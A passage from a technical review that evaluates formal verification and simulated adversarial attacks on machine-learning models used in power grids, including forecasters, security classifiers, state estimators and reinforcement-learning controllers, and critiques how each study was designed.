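Accuracy on a test set covers only the conditions in that set. Formal verification covers a continuous range of inputs, with a mathematical proof that the output stays the same, or within certain limits, everywhere in the range. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis introduced it to power system applications. For a condition $x_0$ that the network labels safe, they solve

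$$\min_{x} \ y_{\text{safe}}(x) - y_{\text{unsafe}}(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_0\|_\infty \leq \epsilon,$$

where the two $y$ terms are the network's scores for the two labels. If the minimum is positive, no change of up to $\epsilon$ in each input can make the network switch to unsafe. They scaled every input to run from 0 to 1, so $\epsilon = 1\%$ means one hundredth of its range.

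To make the problem solvable, they rewrote each neuron as a set of linear conditions with a yes-or-no variable $b$. If $v$ is the number entering the neuron and always lies between $v_{\min}$ and $v_{\max}$, its output $z = \max(0, v)$ satisfies

$$z \geq 0, \quad z \geq v, \quad z \leq v_{\max}\, b, \quad z \leq v - v_{\min}(1-b), \quad b \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Setting $b = 0$ forces the output to zero, and $b = 1$ forces it to equal $v$. An optimisation solver can then search all combinations of $b$ across the network, ruling out large groups at a time. The search can still be very slow. On the 162-bus system, the solver had not found an answer after 50 minutes for a network with 400 neurons. After the researchers set 80% of the network's weights to zero and retrained it, the solver found one in 22 seconds.

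A changed label may be correct, because the altered condition may really be unsafe. The researchers therefore recalculated the true label for each altered condition. In their four case studies, they tested whether the grid could lose a line without exceeding its limits.

| Test system and security calculation | Inputs | Neurons | Accuracy on clean data | Test conditions with a nearby wrong label, $\epsilon = 1\%$ |
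|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-bus, DC model | 4 | 150 | 97.8% | 1.3% |
| 14-bus, nonlinear model, with a stability check | 4 | 150 | 99.8% | Under 1% |
| 162-bus, DC model | 17 | 400 | 99.4% | Under 1% |
| 162-bus, nonlinear model, uncertain demand and wind | 29 | 300 | 90.5% | 31.6% |

The last column leaves out conditions that the network already mislabelled. Three of the four classifiers were robust to small changes, so sensitivity is not inevitable. On the 9-bus system, the researchers added 1,152 of the inputs the network had mislabelled to the training data and retrained it. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean data, but here accuracy rose to 99.5%, and the share in the last column fell to 0.7%.

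They also calculated the largest region in which the network gives a single label. On the 9-bus system, the network with most weights set to zero labelled the grid safe whenever all four inputs were in the lowest 32.7% of their ranges, but the truly safe region extended to only 31.7%. The proof that the label stayed the same was correct, but the region it covered included some unsafe conditions.

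Adding the laws of physics to the search can enlarge the proven region, because it excludes impossible inputs. The researchers imposed power balance by requiring the one generator that was not an input to make up the difference between supply and demand within its own limits. On the 162-bus system with the DC model, they started from zero generation, which is unsafe. Without the power balance condition, they could prove that the network's label stayed unsafe until some generator or wind farm passed 59.4% of its range. Adding the condition raised the figure to 65.2%, close to the true 66.2%, so most of the gap had come from conditions that could not occur. Power balance made no difference for the safe region on the 9-bus system, so its value depends on the property being proved.

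### How large a network verification can handle

Newer tools start by computing guaranteed limits on the network's output instead of running an exact search. They enclose each neuron's response between straight lines and carry these bounds through the network. If the limits are too loose to settle the question, the tool splits the problem into smaller ones. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) tested one such tool, α,β-CROWN, on a 300-bus system. In the hardest case, α,β-CROWN finished in 18 seconds, while a standard solver had not finished after an hour.

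Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, have since studied grids of up to 793 buses. Their largest neural network receives the active and reactive demand of 503 loads, has three hidden layers of 250 neurons and predicts the voltage at every bus. They calculated how far its output could exceed the grid's limits if each load took any value from 60 to 100% of its nominal level. They also trained a second version of each network with a penalty on these worst-case bounds. The table gives the largest violation of a generator's active power limits, in per-unit values (multiples of a fixed reference quantity).

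| Test system | Worst case in 5,000 test samples | Proven ceiling, ordinary training | Proven ceiling, worst-case penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57-bus | 0.10 | 68.89 | 0.73 |
| 118-bus | 1.21 | 70.98 | 2.32 |
| 300-bus | 3.80 | 171.85 | 17.20 |
| 793-bus | 0.75 | 3,820 | 4.66 |

(The test samples are for ordinary training.) A ceiling of 3,820 means only that no input can cause a larger violation, not that any input causes one that large. Giraud and colleagues attribute much of the ceiling's size to loose bounds and a limit of 300 seconds per calculation. The true worst case for that network is between 0.75 and 3,820, a range too wide to be useful to an operator. The worst-case penalty narrowed this range greatly with little loss of accuracy. On the 57-bus system, it also allowed a proof that no line would ever be overloaded. But the proven ceiling for voltage violations on the 793-bus system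 was still 0.35 per unit, a large error for a quantity normally kept close to 1.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a neural network is to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes power-flow problems that use networks with 4,000 to 680,000 parameters and 22 to 402 inputs. The competition also included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Grid problems are hard because checking flows and power balance adds squares, sines and cosines to the network's own calculations.

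Researchers are also starting to verify learned controllers. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to use the same tool to check whether a controller keeps a system stable and which states the system can reach. A proof about a single output would not be enough, because a controller acts repeatedly.

### What a proof covers

A proof holds for every input in its range, regardless of how an attacker finds the perturbation or what they know about the model. Simulated attacks can't provide that assurance, because a better attack might succeed where they failed. An operator could use the model within the proven range and run a full simulation outside it.

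However, researchers choose the range that each proof covers. The proofs by Giraud and colleagues do not apply when a load falls below 60% of its nominal level, and a proof for changes of 1% does not cover consistent false data that change a reading by 20%. The proofs also assume a particular network layout. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) deals with many layouts, but it checks the medium-sized ones empirically because formal verification requires more computation as the system grows.

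Many models predict only generator settings, and a separate solver then calculates the line flows. Giraud and colleagues could not carry their bounds through that solver, so for these models they could verify generator output and voltage but not line flows. They left verifying limits on how fast a generator can change its output to future work.

Verification software can also be wrong. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN came first, with 3,164 correct answers and one that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT came fourth, with 94 such faulty answers. Ladner and colleagues list checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

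Most importantly, robustness does not ensure that the input is true. If a perfectly robust classifier receives false but consistent data, it will correctly classify the state the data describe, but the actual grid will be in a different state.

### Does physics-informed training remove the weakness?

One reply is that the models are sensitive because they learn from data alone. Physics-informed training adds a penalty to the loss whenever a prediction breaks a physical law or an operating limit:

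$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{data}} + \lambda L_{\text{physics}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The argument has some force. The equations of power flow hold in rare conditions as well as common ones, so they could guide a model where examples are missing.

The available tests of physics-informed training are not encouraging, though none of them directly tested an attack. The ordinary networks in the 793-bus study were trained with physics-informed penalties for unbalanced power, overloaded lines and voltages outside their limits, but their proven ceilings were still very large. Those penalties applied only at the training examples, whereas the worst-case penalty that lowered the ceilings applied to the whole range of inputs. This is weak evidence against physics-informed training, because loose bounds explain part of the result and the study did not include an otherwise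 identical network trained without physics.

*ML-OPF-Bench* tested the claim about rare conditions more directly by comparing six physics-informed methods with purely data-driven ones and with hybrids that correct the model's output afterwards. Under heavy load and congestion, the correction step did more than the training method to keep results within the grid's limits. The correction takes extra computing time, which reduces the speed advantage that makes learned models attractive.

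Physics-informed training would also be limited even if it worked perfectly. It might teach a model to ignore the physically impossible part of a perturbation, $q$, but the consistent part, $Hc$, obeys the equations, so physics provides no basis for rejecting it. Correcting the output afterwards has the same limitation, because if an attacker has falsified the demand, the correction produces a workable plan for the wrong demand.

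## Simulations of forecasters, classifiers and state estimators under attack

Formal verification is slow or inconclusive for many neural networks, so most of the evidence on evasion comes from simulated attacks. Researchers train a model, alter its inputs and measure how much its error grows. The results are hard to interpret without comparisons, because random noise of the same size might do as much damage, the altered inputs might describe something no grid could produce, and a defence might lose more accuracy than it saves.

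### The experiments of 2018

Chen and colleagues attacked two models without knowing their parameters, using a surrogate trained on the same data. One was a small neural network that classified simulated voltage signals as normal signals, sags (brief drops in voltage), impulses or distorted waves. Its accuracy on 200 test signals fell from 97.5% to 67.5% when the attacker altered 40% of the values in each signal, with the perturbation setting at 0.1.

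In the introduction to the same paper, Chen and colleagues report that the classifier misclassified over 70% of the altered signals. They do not say which setting produced this figure, but it cannot be the one above, where the classifier misclassified 32.5%. The figure may come from a stronger attack, since accuracy kept falling as they altered more values by larger amounts.

The other model forecast the electricity use of a simulated 12-storey office building in Seattle. Its inputs included temperature settings, the number of people in the building and sunlight. The attacker altered 10% of the inputs.

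| Perturbation setting | Average change in temperature | Average change in occupancy | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 5.29% |
| 0.01 | 0.35% | 2.44% | 25.90% |
| 0.03 | 1.07% | 6.94% | 31.55% |
| 0.05 | 1.86% | 12.36% | 55.37% |

Even the smallest perturbation raised the error almost fivefold. These figures come from a single week in a single building, and forecasting the demand of a whole region is a different task. Chen and colleagues did not test random noise or a defence, and they limited only the size and number of the changes. People choose a building's temperature settings, so a manager could compare the false values with the real ones.

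### Attacks compared with random noise

The best-controlled test was on wind power forecasting. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023) attacked two models that forecast wind power eight hours ahead, using real data on wind power and forecast wind speeds. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a type designed for sequences, predicted a single wind farm's output. A convolutional neural network (CNN), a type developed for images, predicted wind power output for all of Germany from weather maps.

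The attacker knew every parameter but could change each wind speed by at most about 0.5 metres per second. A change that small never shifts the output of a common type of turbine by more than 10% of its maximum. As a control, the team drew 100 random perturbations of the same size and kept the most damaging one. The table gives the error as a percentage of installed capacity.

| Input | Single wind farm (LSTM) | Germany (CNN) |
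|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12.90% | 5.24% |
| Random noise | 13.01% | 5.22% |
| Attack | 15.30% | 46.18% |

Noise barely affected either model, so the CNN failed because of the pattern of the changes rather than their size. Its error was far larger than any real change in wind of that size could explain. The LSTM's responses, by contrast, were largely consistent with physics. In one example, the attacker had to change wind speeds by up to about 10 metres per second to make the model's forecast closely follow a chosen curve, and the false wind speeds often took on the shape of the false forecast.

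Much of the difference probably comes from the number of inputs. The LSTM uses eight forecast wind speeds, while the CNN uses five maps of 8,500 points each, or 42,500 inputs, for each hour it predicts. In a linear model with equal weights, changes that all push the output in the same direction would move it about 3 times as far as random changes of the same size with eight inputs, and about 200 times as far with 42,500. But the attack did not have to preserve the close relation between wind speeds at neighbouring points, so a perturbation that looked like real weather might do less damage.

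Weather data are a natural target because they bypass the residual test. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019) used false temperatures to mislead load forecasts. *On Vulnerability of Renewable Energy Forecasting* (Ruan and colleagues, 2023) altered online weather forecasts to mislead predictions of renewable output, and assessed the resulting economic losses and hazards on a 30-bus test system.

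For power quality, Tian and colleagues trained a classifier on simulated voltage and current signals of 17 types. The classifier was 98.5% accurate even though the signals contained random noise of about 3.2% of the signal's size. An attacker who knew the classifier's parameters cut its accuracy to 2.1% with perturbations averaging only 0.5% of the signal's size, about a sixth of the noise. They did not test the effect of random noise separately.

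The same attack largely failed when the attacker did not know the classifier's parameters. Perturbations calculated for each signal on a surrogate misled the real classifier in only 3.5 to 5.3% of cases. They were just large enough to cross the surrogate's boundary between two classes, and the real classifier's boundary lies in a slightly different place. A single perturbation used for all signals misled it in 73 to 76% of cases, but this perturbation was also about five times as large, which may explain part of its success.

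Ardito, Deldjoo and colleagues (2024), in *Machine-learned Adversarial Attacks against Fault Prediction Systems in Smart Electrical Grids*, compared adversarial attacks with random noise. Their neural networks identified the zone and type of short circuits on a simulated 13-node distribution grid, and the attacker knew all the networks' parameters. With the perturbation limit at 0.04, the strongest attack lowered accuracy from 71% to 16% for the zone and from 46% to 5% for the type. Random noise lowered accuracy far less. Under attack, the network identified the zone less accurately than guessing among the four zones, which would be right 25% of the time. But a utility would be unlikely to rely on a network that identifies the fault type correctly less than half the time on clean data.

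In *GAN-GRID*, by Efatinasab, Brighente and colleagues (2024), random noise came much closer to matching the attacks. They trained models to predict whether a simulated four-node grid would be stable. With perturbations limited to 0.5 on normalised inputs, attacks that used the model's parameters cut an LSTM's accuracy from 99.9% to about 38%, and random noise cut it to 49.7%. They allowed up to 50 random tries per input and kept one that worked, which is a crude search rather than ordinary meter error. But Heinrich and colleagues allowed 100 tries and found almost no effect. The perturbation in the stability test was probably large enough that its pattern hardly mattered.

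### Whether the altered inputs could occur

Ardito and colleagues changed the 48 features that their networks receive, rather than the voltages from which software calculates them. The features include a signal's maximum, its energy and measures of its shape. They cannot vary independently because they all describe the same waveform. An attacker who could falsify only the voltages would need a waveform with exactly the altered features, and such a waveform may not exist.

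The main attack in *GAN-GRID* uses a neural network to turn random numbers, rather than a true reading, into the 12 quantities that describe the small grid, such as how quickly producers and consumers react to price changes. The attacker trains this network using only the stability model's outputs. The stability model labelled 99% of the resulting data as stable.

Efatinasab and colleagues counted only the stability model's labels and did not simulate the invented grids, so that success rate does not measure how often the model was wrong. The invented values tended to be smaller than the originals. Fast reactions generally make this kind of grid more stable, so many of the labels may have been correct. The false data could still hide a real instability from an operator, and making the model more robust would not prevent that. A check for unusual data might catch the false data, since the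 invented values were distributed differently from the originals. Efatinasab and colleagues recommend such a check, along with adversarial training, but did not test either.

Attacks on learned state estimators come closer to the problem of keeping false data consistent. Distribution grids have few meters, so researchers have trained models to estimate voltages directly from the readings. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based State Estimation in Power Distribution Systems*, Afrin and Ardakanian (2023) attacked three such models on a 33-bus test system with consumption data from New York apartments. The models took 192 consumption figures and 18 voltages as input.

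The attacker did not know the estimator's parameters but could read and alter all 210 values and see the estimates. The attacker used a surrogate to calculate false readings, and at least 95% of the altered sets of readings passed the residual test. In a stealthier version, the attacker did not change the readings that normally vary little, which allowed perturbations almost three times as large at the same detection rate.

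However, the residual test in this experiment was unusually lenient. Afrin and Ardakanian scaled each residual by the amount the reading varies over a day rather than by the meter's typical error. Household demand changes between night and evening by far more than that error, so their test tolerated mismatches that an ordinary one would probably flag. The result therefore shows that false readings can go undetected within the daily variation in demand, but not that they are consistent with the laws of power flow. Afrin and Ardakanian did not compare the attack with random noise, and they left adversarial training to future work.

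### Graph networks and pretrained forecasters

Newer models have more built-in knowledge of the grid or far more training data, and either might make them harder to mislead. A graph neural network has connections that follow the grid's layout of buses and lines. *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (Parker, 2026) tested one with about 7.5 million parameters that approximates the full nonlinear power flow equations on a 14-bus system. The model was among the best of its kind in a recent benchmark.

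Parker looked for conditions in which the model predicts an acceptable voltage although the true voltage is well below the limit. Starting from a training example $x_0$, the search solves

$$\min_{x} \ \|x - x_0\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v_{\text{model}}(x) \geq 0.94, \quad v_{\text{true}}(x) \leq 0.90, \quad x_{\min} \leq x \leq x_{\max},$$

where $v$ is the voltage at a chosen bus in per-unit values, and the $\ell_1$ norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. The true voltage comes from solving the power flow equations, so every condition that the search finds is physically possible. It succeeded in 64 of 90 attempts with full access to the model, usually by changing one or two inputs. In one case, a change of 0.04 at a single bus was enough. A separate search for the largest error found predictions that were wrong by up to 0.08 per unit, even though Parker kept every load fixed.

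The model's training included a penalty for breaking the power flow equations. The experiment therefore gives more direct evidence than the studies of worst-case bounds do that physics-informed training leaves such errors in place. However, Parker did not train a version without the penalty for comparison. Many of the errors occurred near the lower voltage limit, and Parker suggests adding more training examples there. The experiment did not include random noise or a defence.

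These errors are more a problem of reliability than of evasion. If the grid is in condition $x_0$ and an attacker reports $x$, the low voltage that the model misses does not exist. The errors become dangerous when the grid actually moves to $x$, which could happen without an attacker, for example if dispatch software used the model to search for cheaper settings and chose that condition.

Pretrained forecasters learn from large collections of time series in many fields, and can then predict electricity demand without further training. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six such models by giving them 128 past values of a series, some of which the attacker had altered. The table gives the increase in error as a multiple of the error on unaltered data, so a value of 1 means the error doubled. The study did not run the white-box attack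 on the last two models.

| Model | Electricity, white-box | Electricity, black-box | Solar, white-box | Solar, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 27.25 | 1.45 | 48.79 | 3.03 |
| TimeMoE | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 1.43 |
| UniTS | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Moirai | 0.31 | 0.06 | 1.05 | 0.72 |
| Chronos | – | 0.05 | – | 0.63 |
| TabPFN-TS | – | 0.53 | – | 1.64 |

Robustness varies so much among the models that pretraining alone is a poor predictor of it. TimesFM did very badly against a white-box attacker, who knew its parameters, while UniTS's error on electricity data rose by only 18%. The black-box attack did about twice as much damage to TimeMoE as the white-box attack. An attacker who knows more should never do worse, so the white-box attack probably failed for a technical reason. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that TimeMoE's design, which passes each input through only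 some of the model's parts, disrupts the calculation that the attack relies on.

The perturbations in this test were also large. The limit on each change ranged from a quarter of the input's variance to all of it. If a series is scaled to a variance of 1, the upper limit is one standard deviation, far more than the error of a working meter. The main comparison did not include random noise, and the team tested no defences. Longer inputs improved forecasts on clean data but made attacks more damaging. With half the values altered, lengthening the input from 128 to 512 values raised the error under white-box attack more than sevenfold.

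Even without an attacker, unreliable inputs can change which forecaster is best. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (2026) compared forecasters when inputs such as weather forecasts were uncertain. Chronos-2, a pretrained model, was consistently among the most accurate, but TimesNet, an ordinary neural network trained for the task, was more robust to severe uncertainty. An operator who chooses a forecaster only by its accuracy on good data could therefore pick a less robust one.

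Some recent defences check the forecaster's input and leave the forecaster unchanged. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) proposes an add-on detector for TimeGPT, Time-LLM and TimesFM, and *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) adds repair and auditing for the same three models. Checking the input avoids the loss of accuracy on clean data that retraining can cause, but the detector is a second model that an attacker can try to evade.

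### The price of adversarial training

Adversarial training worked well for the German wind forecaster, less well for the power-quality classifier and hardly at all for the single wind farms. To compare the benefit with the cost, suppose that an attacker alters a share $p$ of all inputs. If the training costs $c$ percentage points on clean inputs and gains $g$ points on attacked ones, it improves average performance only when

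$$p > \frac{c}{c + g}.$$

| Model and measure | Clean inputs, before and after | Attacked inputs, before and after | Share of inputs attacked at which the training breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind power in Germany, error | 5.24% → 6.22% | 46.18% → 7.77% | 2.5% |
| Power quality, accuracy | 98.5% → 83.1% | 2.1% → 93.3% | 14% |
| Single wind farms, error | 12.90% → 13.24% | 15.30% → 14.99% | 52% |

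No operator would expect an attacker to falsify one in seven of its voltage signals. But the calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, and an attacker would choose a moment when an error does the most harm. For the German forecaster, a fifth more error every day might be worth accepting to avoid one disastrous forecast. For the single wind farms, the training has almost no benefit, because the LSTM was already fairly robust.

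The 93.3% figure for power quality also overstates how well the defence works. Tian and colleagues measured it with false signals calculated for the original classifier, whereas a real attacker could calculate new ones for the retrained classifier. In a separate test, three rounds of retraining tripled the average perturbation an attacker needed, to about 1.5% of the signal's size, which is still less than half the noise already in the signals.

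The loss of clean accuracy is avoidable. The 9-bus security classifier that Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis retrained became more accurate on clean data because they gave it new examples with recalculated, correct labels. Tian and colleagues instead gave each altered signal the label of the original, which taught their classifier to ignore small differences, perhaps including some that distinguish one type of disturbance from another.

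### When a larger error does less harm

Operators often use a voltage estimate to decide whether the voltage is within its limits. An estimate can be far from the true voltage and still lead to the right decision if both are on the same side of the limit. Afrin and Ardakanian therefore also counted how often each estimator judged correctly whether a voltage was within 5% of its nominal value. The ranges in the table cover different surrogates and both versions of the attack, along with white-box attacks on two of the estimators.

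| Estimator | Error, clean | Error under attack | Correct judgements, clean | Correct judgements under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three neural networks combined | 0.00003 | 0.12 to 1.02 | 99.99% | 36 to 80% |
| Nearest neighbours (looks up similar past readings) | 0.0008 | 0.03 to 0.23 | 99.5% | 31 to 88% |
| CNN | 0.003 | 0.03 to 0.05 | 97.2% | 62 to 81% |

The estimator with the smallest error on clean data had the largest error under attack, and the CNN, which was the least accurate on clean data, was the most robust. One test system is not enough to establish a general rule, but the result is another reason not to choose a model by its accuracy on clean data alone.

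The largest error did not cause the most wrong judgements. Against the combined networks, the stealthier attack with full knowledge of the model caused an error of 1.02 and left 39.6% of judgements correct, while an attack built with a simple surrogate model caused an error of 0.66 and left 36.0% correct.

The share of correct judgements does not distinguish missed violations, which can leave equipment exposed to a harmful voltage, from false alarms, which can lead to unnecessary corrections. Under one attack, 71% of an estimator's judgements were correct. An estimator that never reported a violation would have scored higher, because about 75% of the voltages were within their limits. The attacked estimator missed a third of the real violations and raised a false alarm for 27% of the normal voltages.

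A very large forecast error may defeat the attacker's purpose. Germany had 63.9 gigawatts of wind capacity in 2021, so an error of 46% is almost 30 gigawatts, which an operator would probably notice. Heinrich and colleagues make the same point about attacks that simply maximise the error. They found that the CNN was also highly vulnerable to attacks that keep the forecast within a chosen range or make it follow a chosen curve. A forecast that is wrong by a few gigawatts in a plausible direction is harder to catch, and its harm depends on how much reserve the operator has at that hour.

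## Simulations that follow a model's error into grid operation

A wrong output harms the grid only when an operator or an automatic system acts on it. In most attack simulations, researchers measure only the model's output. In some, they also pass a false forecast to a program that schedules power plants, or let a controller operate equipment based on manipulated inputs, and then calculate the effects on flows, voltages and customers.

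### How a false reading feeds back into the grid

Write $s_t$ for the condition of the grid at time $t$, $u_t$ for the control action, and $d_t$ for outside influences such as demand and sunshine. A learned controller $\pi$ receives the true condition plus the attacker's perturbation $r_t$:

$$u_t = \pi(s_t + r_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = F(s_t, u_t, d_t).$$

$F$ stands for the physics of the grid. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (Chen, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) studies attacks on this loop. The perturbation appears only in the first equation because the attacker changes the data the controller receives and cannot change the grid directly. But the controller's wrong action changes the grid, and the grid's new condition produces the next readings.

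In a typical image experiment, a classifier labels a photograph and the researcher records whether the label is right. The label does not affect the next photograph. Feedback therefore distinguishes the grid from image benchmarks, but not from every use of image recognition. A self-driving car that brakes for a misread sign, for example, also has a feedback loop.

Feedback can hide an attack. Suppose a voltage should be 1.00 per unit, and an attacker makes the meter read 0.03 too high. At each step, a simple controller corrects half of the reading's deviation. It lowers the true voltage from 1.00 to 0.985, then to 0.9775, and eventually to 0.97. The meter then reads 1.00, so the operator sees nothing wrong even though the voltage customers receive is 3% low.

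This can happen without any machine learning. The simple controller responds in proportion to the reading, so its final error equals the false 0.03. But a neural network may respond to the same 0.03 with a much larger action.

An attacker can also plan ahead, by choosing a sequence of perturbations that does the most damage over time:

$$\max_{r_1, \dots, r_T} \ \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t, u_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|r_t\| \leq \delta \ \text{for every } t,$$

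where $C$ measures cost or damage. For example, false readings in the afternoon could make a controller empty a battery that the grid will need at the evening peak.

A day-ahead demand forecast has a looser connection to the grid. The power plant schedule depends on the forecast but does not affect the weather. An error in the forecast carries into the schedule and then into grid operation.

### From false temperatures to load shedding

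Chen, Tan and Zhang, in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, simulated how a load forecaster's errors affect grid operation. They used hourly Swiss demand from January 2015 to May 2017 and day-ahead weather forecasts for cities such as Zurich and Basel. They trained three forecasters: an ordinary feed-forward neural network, a recurrent network, which processes the hours in sequence, and an LSTM.

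The attacker did not know the forecasters' parameters and could alter only the temperatures, each by at most 4°F (about 2.2°C). The attacker trained a surrogate in one version of the attack, and in the other queried the real forecaster and observed how its output changed. The table gives the average error as a percentage of demand.

| Forecaster | Clean data | Attack using a surrogate | Attack using queries |
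|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent network | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

Even a change of 1°F moved the recurrent network's forecast by more than 500 megawatts at some hours. Swiss demand in the data was normally between 6,500 and 9,500 megawatts.

The team then simulated the operator's decisions. A unit commitment program used the false forecast to choose which of seven generators would run the next day, with a reserve of 3% of forecast demand. A dispatch program then tried to meet the actual demand with those generators, and the simulation shed load if their capacity was too small. The team also counted the days on which demand changed faster than the running generators' ramp limits allowed them to follow.

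| Result over ten weeks (70 days) | Attack using a surrogate | Attack using queries |
|---|---|---|
| Days with load shedding | 19 (27%) | 22 (31%) |
| Days with a broken ramp limit | 63 (90%) | 60 (86%) |

These figures are for attacks that lowered the forecast. If true demand is 9,000 megawatts and the false forecast is 8,000, the 3% reserve adds 240 megawatts, so the plan covers 8,240 and leaves up to 760 uncovered. In general, a reserve of 3% of the forecast covers an underestimate of about 2.9% of true demand. The average error on clean data was well below that level, and the average error under attack was at least three times as high.

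The actual shortage may be smaller than 760 megawatts because generators are switched on whole. The seven generators had a total capacity of 11,900 megawatts, or 1,700 each if they were equal. Covering 8,240 megawatts would then take five generators, which could supply 8,500, so the shortage would be 500. If the false forecast were 8,300 megawatts, the plan would have to cover 8,549, which would take a sixth generator, and nobody would lose power. A small difference in the forecast can therefore determine whether the attack causes an outage. On one simulated day, the false forecast left a 1,500-megawatt generator switched off, and demand exceeded the running capacity.

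When the attacker raised the forecast instead, the program started more generators than necessary. Small temperature changes added little to the cost, but larger ones added, on some days, four to five times the normal hourly operating cost of about $72,000. If that was the increase for a whole day, it added 17 to 21% to a daily cost of about $1.7 million.

### What an operator could do within the day

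The simulated operator makes one plan and can correct it only by shedding load. A real operator would see demand rising above the forecast early in the day, often hours before the peak. New forecasts also arrive during the day, as often as every five minutes at PJM. False temperatures could distort these forecasts too, but they could not change the demand the operator had already measured.

The operator could then start gas turbines or hydroelectric plants, which start within minutes, buy power from neighbouring countries, or pay large customers to use less. Switzerland gets more than half of its electricity from hydropower and has strong connections to its neighbours, so the real Swiss grid is far more flexible than the simulated one. A grid that relies on large steam plants is less flexible because they start too slowly to fix a shortage the operator discovers in the morning.

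After a few days of forecasts 1,000 megawatts too low, most operators would add a margin or switch to another weather service. The simulation applies the attack for all ten weeks without any such reaction.

Other choices in the study also favour the attacker. The surrogate was trained on the same data as the real forecaster, and the attacker knew which type of model the operator used. Chen, Tan and Zhang acknowledge that less or different data could weaken the attack. The version with queries needs access to the forecaster, which they consider possible where companies sell forecasts as a service. They did not test random temperature errors of the same size.

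They also don't report how often load shedding or ramp-limit violations occur with clean forecasts. This omission matters more for the ramp limits, because the dispatch program solves each hour separately without enforcing them, so some might be broken even without an attack.

The model may also understate the harm, because it has no transmission lines and lets any running generator serve any customer. On a real grid, a line at its limit may keep spare power from reaching the place that needs it, and the team expects more severe effects once a model includes such constraints. An attacker could also wait for a day with little spare capacity. The study gives good evidence that false weather data can ruin a day-ahead plan, but its outage rate of 27 to 31% is weak evidence of how often customers would actually lose power.

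Higher costs are a more likely result than outages. Zhang and colleagues report that when Ruan and colleagues attacked renewable forecasts, a 10% error in the weather data more than tripled the error of a solar forecast and caused an average loss of more than $700 every ten minutes. They add that altering only the weather data might be easy to notice, because weather forecasts are usually public.

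The review also describes an attack on forecasts of inertia, the resistance of a grid's rotating machines to changes in frequency. The attacker tried to keep the forecast error small while making the grid as expensive as possible to operate. Changing the inputs by 5% raised the forecast error by only 2 to 3%. An operator who watches only forecast accuracy could miss such an attack.

### Controllers for voltage and network layout

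Chen, Arnold and colleagues tested whether false readings do more harm to a learned controller than to a conventional one. Each controller adjusted generators and batteries to keep voltages and line flows within limits. They trained two controllers by reinforcement learning, using PPO and A2C, and compared them with model predictive control, which calculates its actions from a simplified model of the grid.

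The attacker could query each controller and change its input by up to 5%. The researchers scored the controllers with a penalty for energy losses, overloaded lines and bad voltages, so lower scores are better.

| Grid and controller | No attack | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-bus, model predictive control | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 6-bus, PPO | 0.13 | 3.11 | 5.91 |
| 6-bus, A2C | 0.31 | 0.76 | 3.06 |
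| 39-bus, model predictive control | 1.41 | 1.55 | 2.44 |
| 39-bus, PPO | 2.91 | 1.72 | 15.44 |
| 39-bus, A2C | 1.42 | 2.22 | 8.21 |

On the 39-bus grid, the attack added about 1 to the conventional controller's penalty, 7 to A2C's and 13 to PPO's. This is unusually direct evidence that a learned component can make the same kind of false data more harmful. A likely reason is that model predictive control accounts for the grid's limits in calculating each action, whereas the learned controllers were only penalized for breaking them during training.

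The results vary a lot, however. PPO did better with random noise than without it on the 39-bus grid, and on the 6-bus grid noise alone did about half as much damage as the attack. PPO's penalty under attack on the 39-bus grid had a standard deviation of 12.5, almost as large as its average.

Another attack tried to overload a particular line on the 6-bus grid. The false readings made the PPO controller charge a battery at peak demand, when it should have discharged it. The line exceeded its limit for more than eight hours in a 24-hour test. Model predictive control kept the flow further from the limit on average.

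Chen, Arnold and colleagues also attacked a controller that switches a grid's lines and rearranges connections at its substations. They used the simulator from Learning to Run a Power Network, a competition for programs that try to keep a grid running for as long as possible. The controller lasted an average of 17.9 steps with true readings, 14.4 with random noise and 4.9 under attack.

The standard deviations in the paper cannot be right. The one for the runs with noise is 495 steps, but 200 runs averaging 14.4 steps could not have a standard deviation above about 204. If the figures are variances, the drop under attack is much too large to be due to chance. Even then, 17.9 steps is a short run, and a weak controller might be easier to mislead than a good one.

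Better controllers were vulnerable too. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, successfully attacked several winners of the same competition, both with and without knowledge of their parameters. They also trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, so it could learn which false readings were effective over a whole run.

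Such a strategy includes choosing when to attack. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that targets another layout controller only when the best action is much better than the alternatives. At other moments several actions are almost equally good, so a wrong choice does little harm. The attack lowered the controller's performance by 32% and could split the network into separate parts.

Errors can also spread between controllers. In one simulated district, each building had its own learned controller, which was supposed to smooth demand. One malicious controller misled the others with false observations, and the district's demand then rose and fell 41% more steeply, according to the same review.

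### Preventing an emergency load-shedding decision

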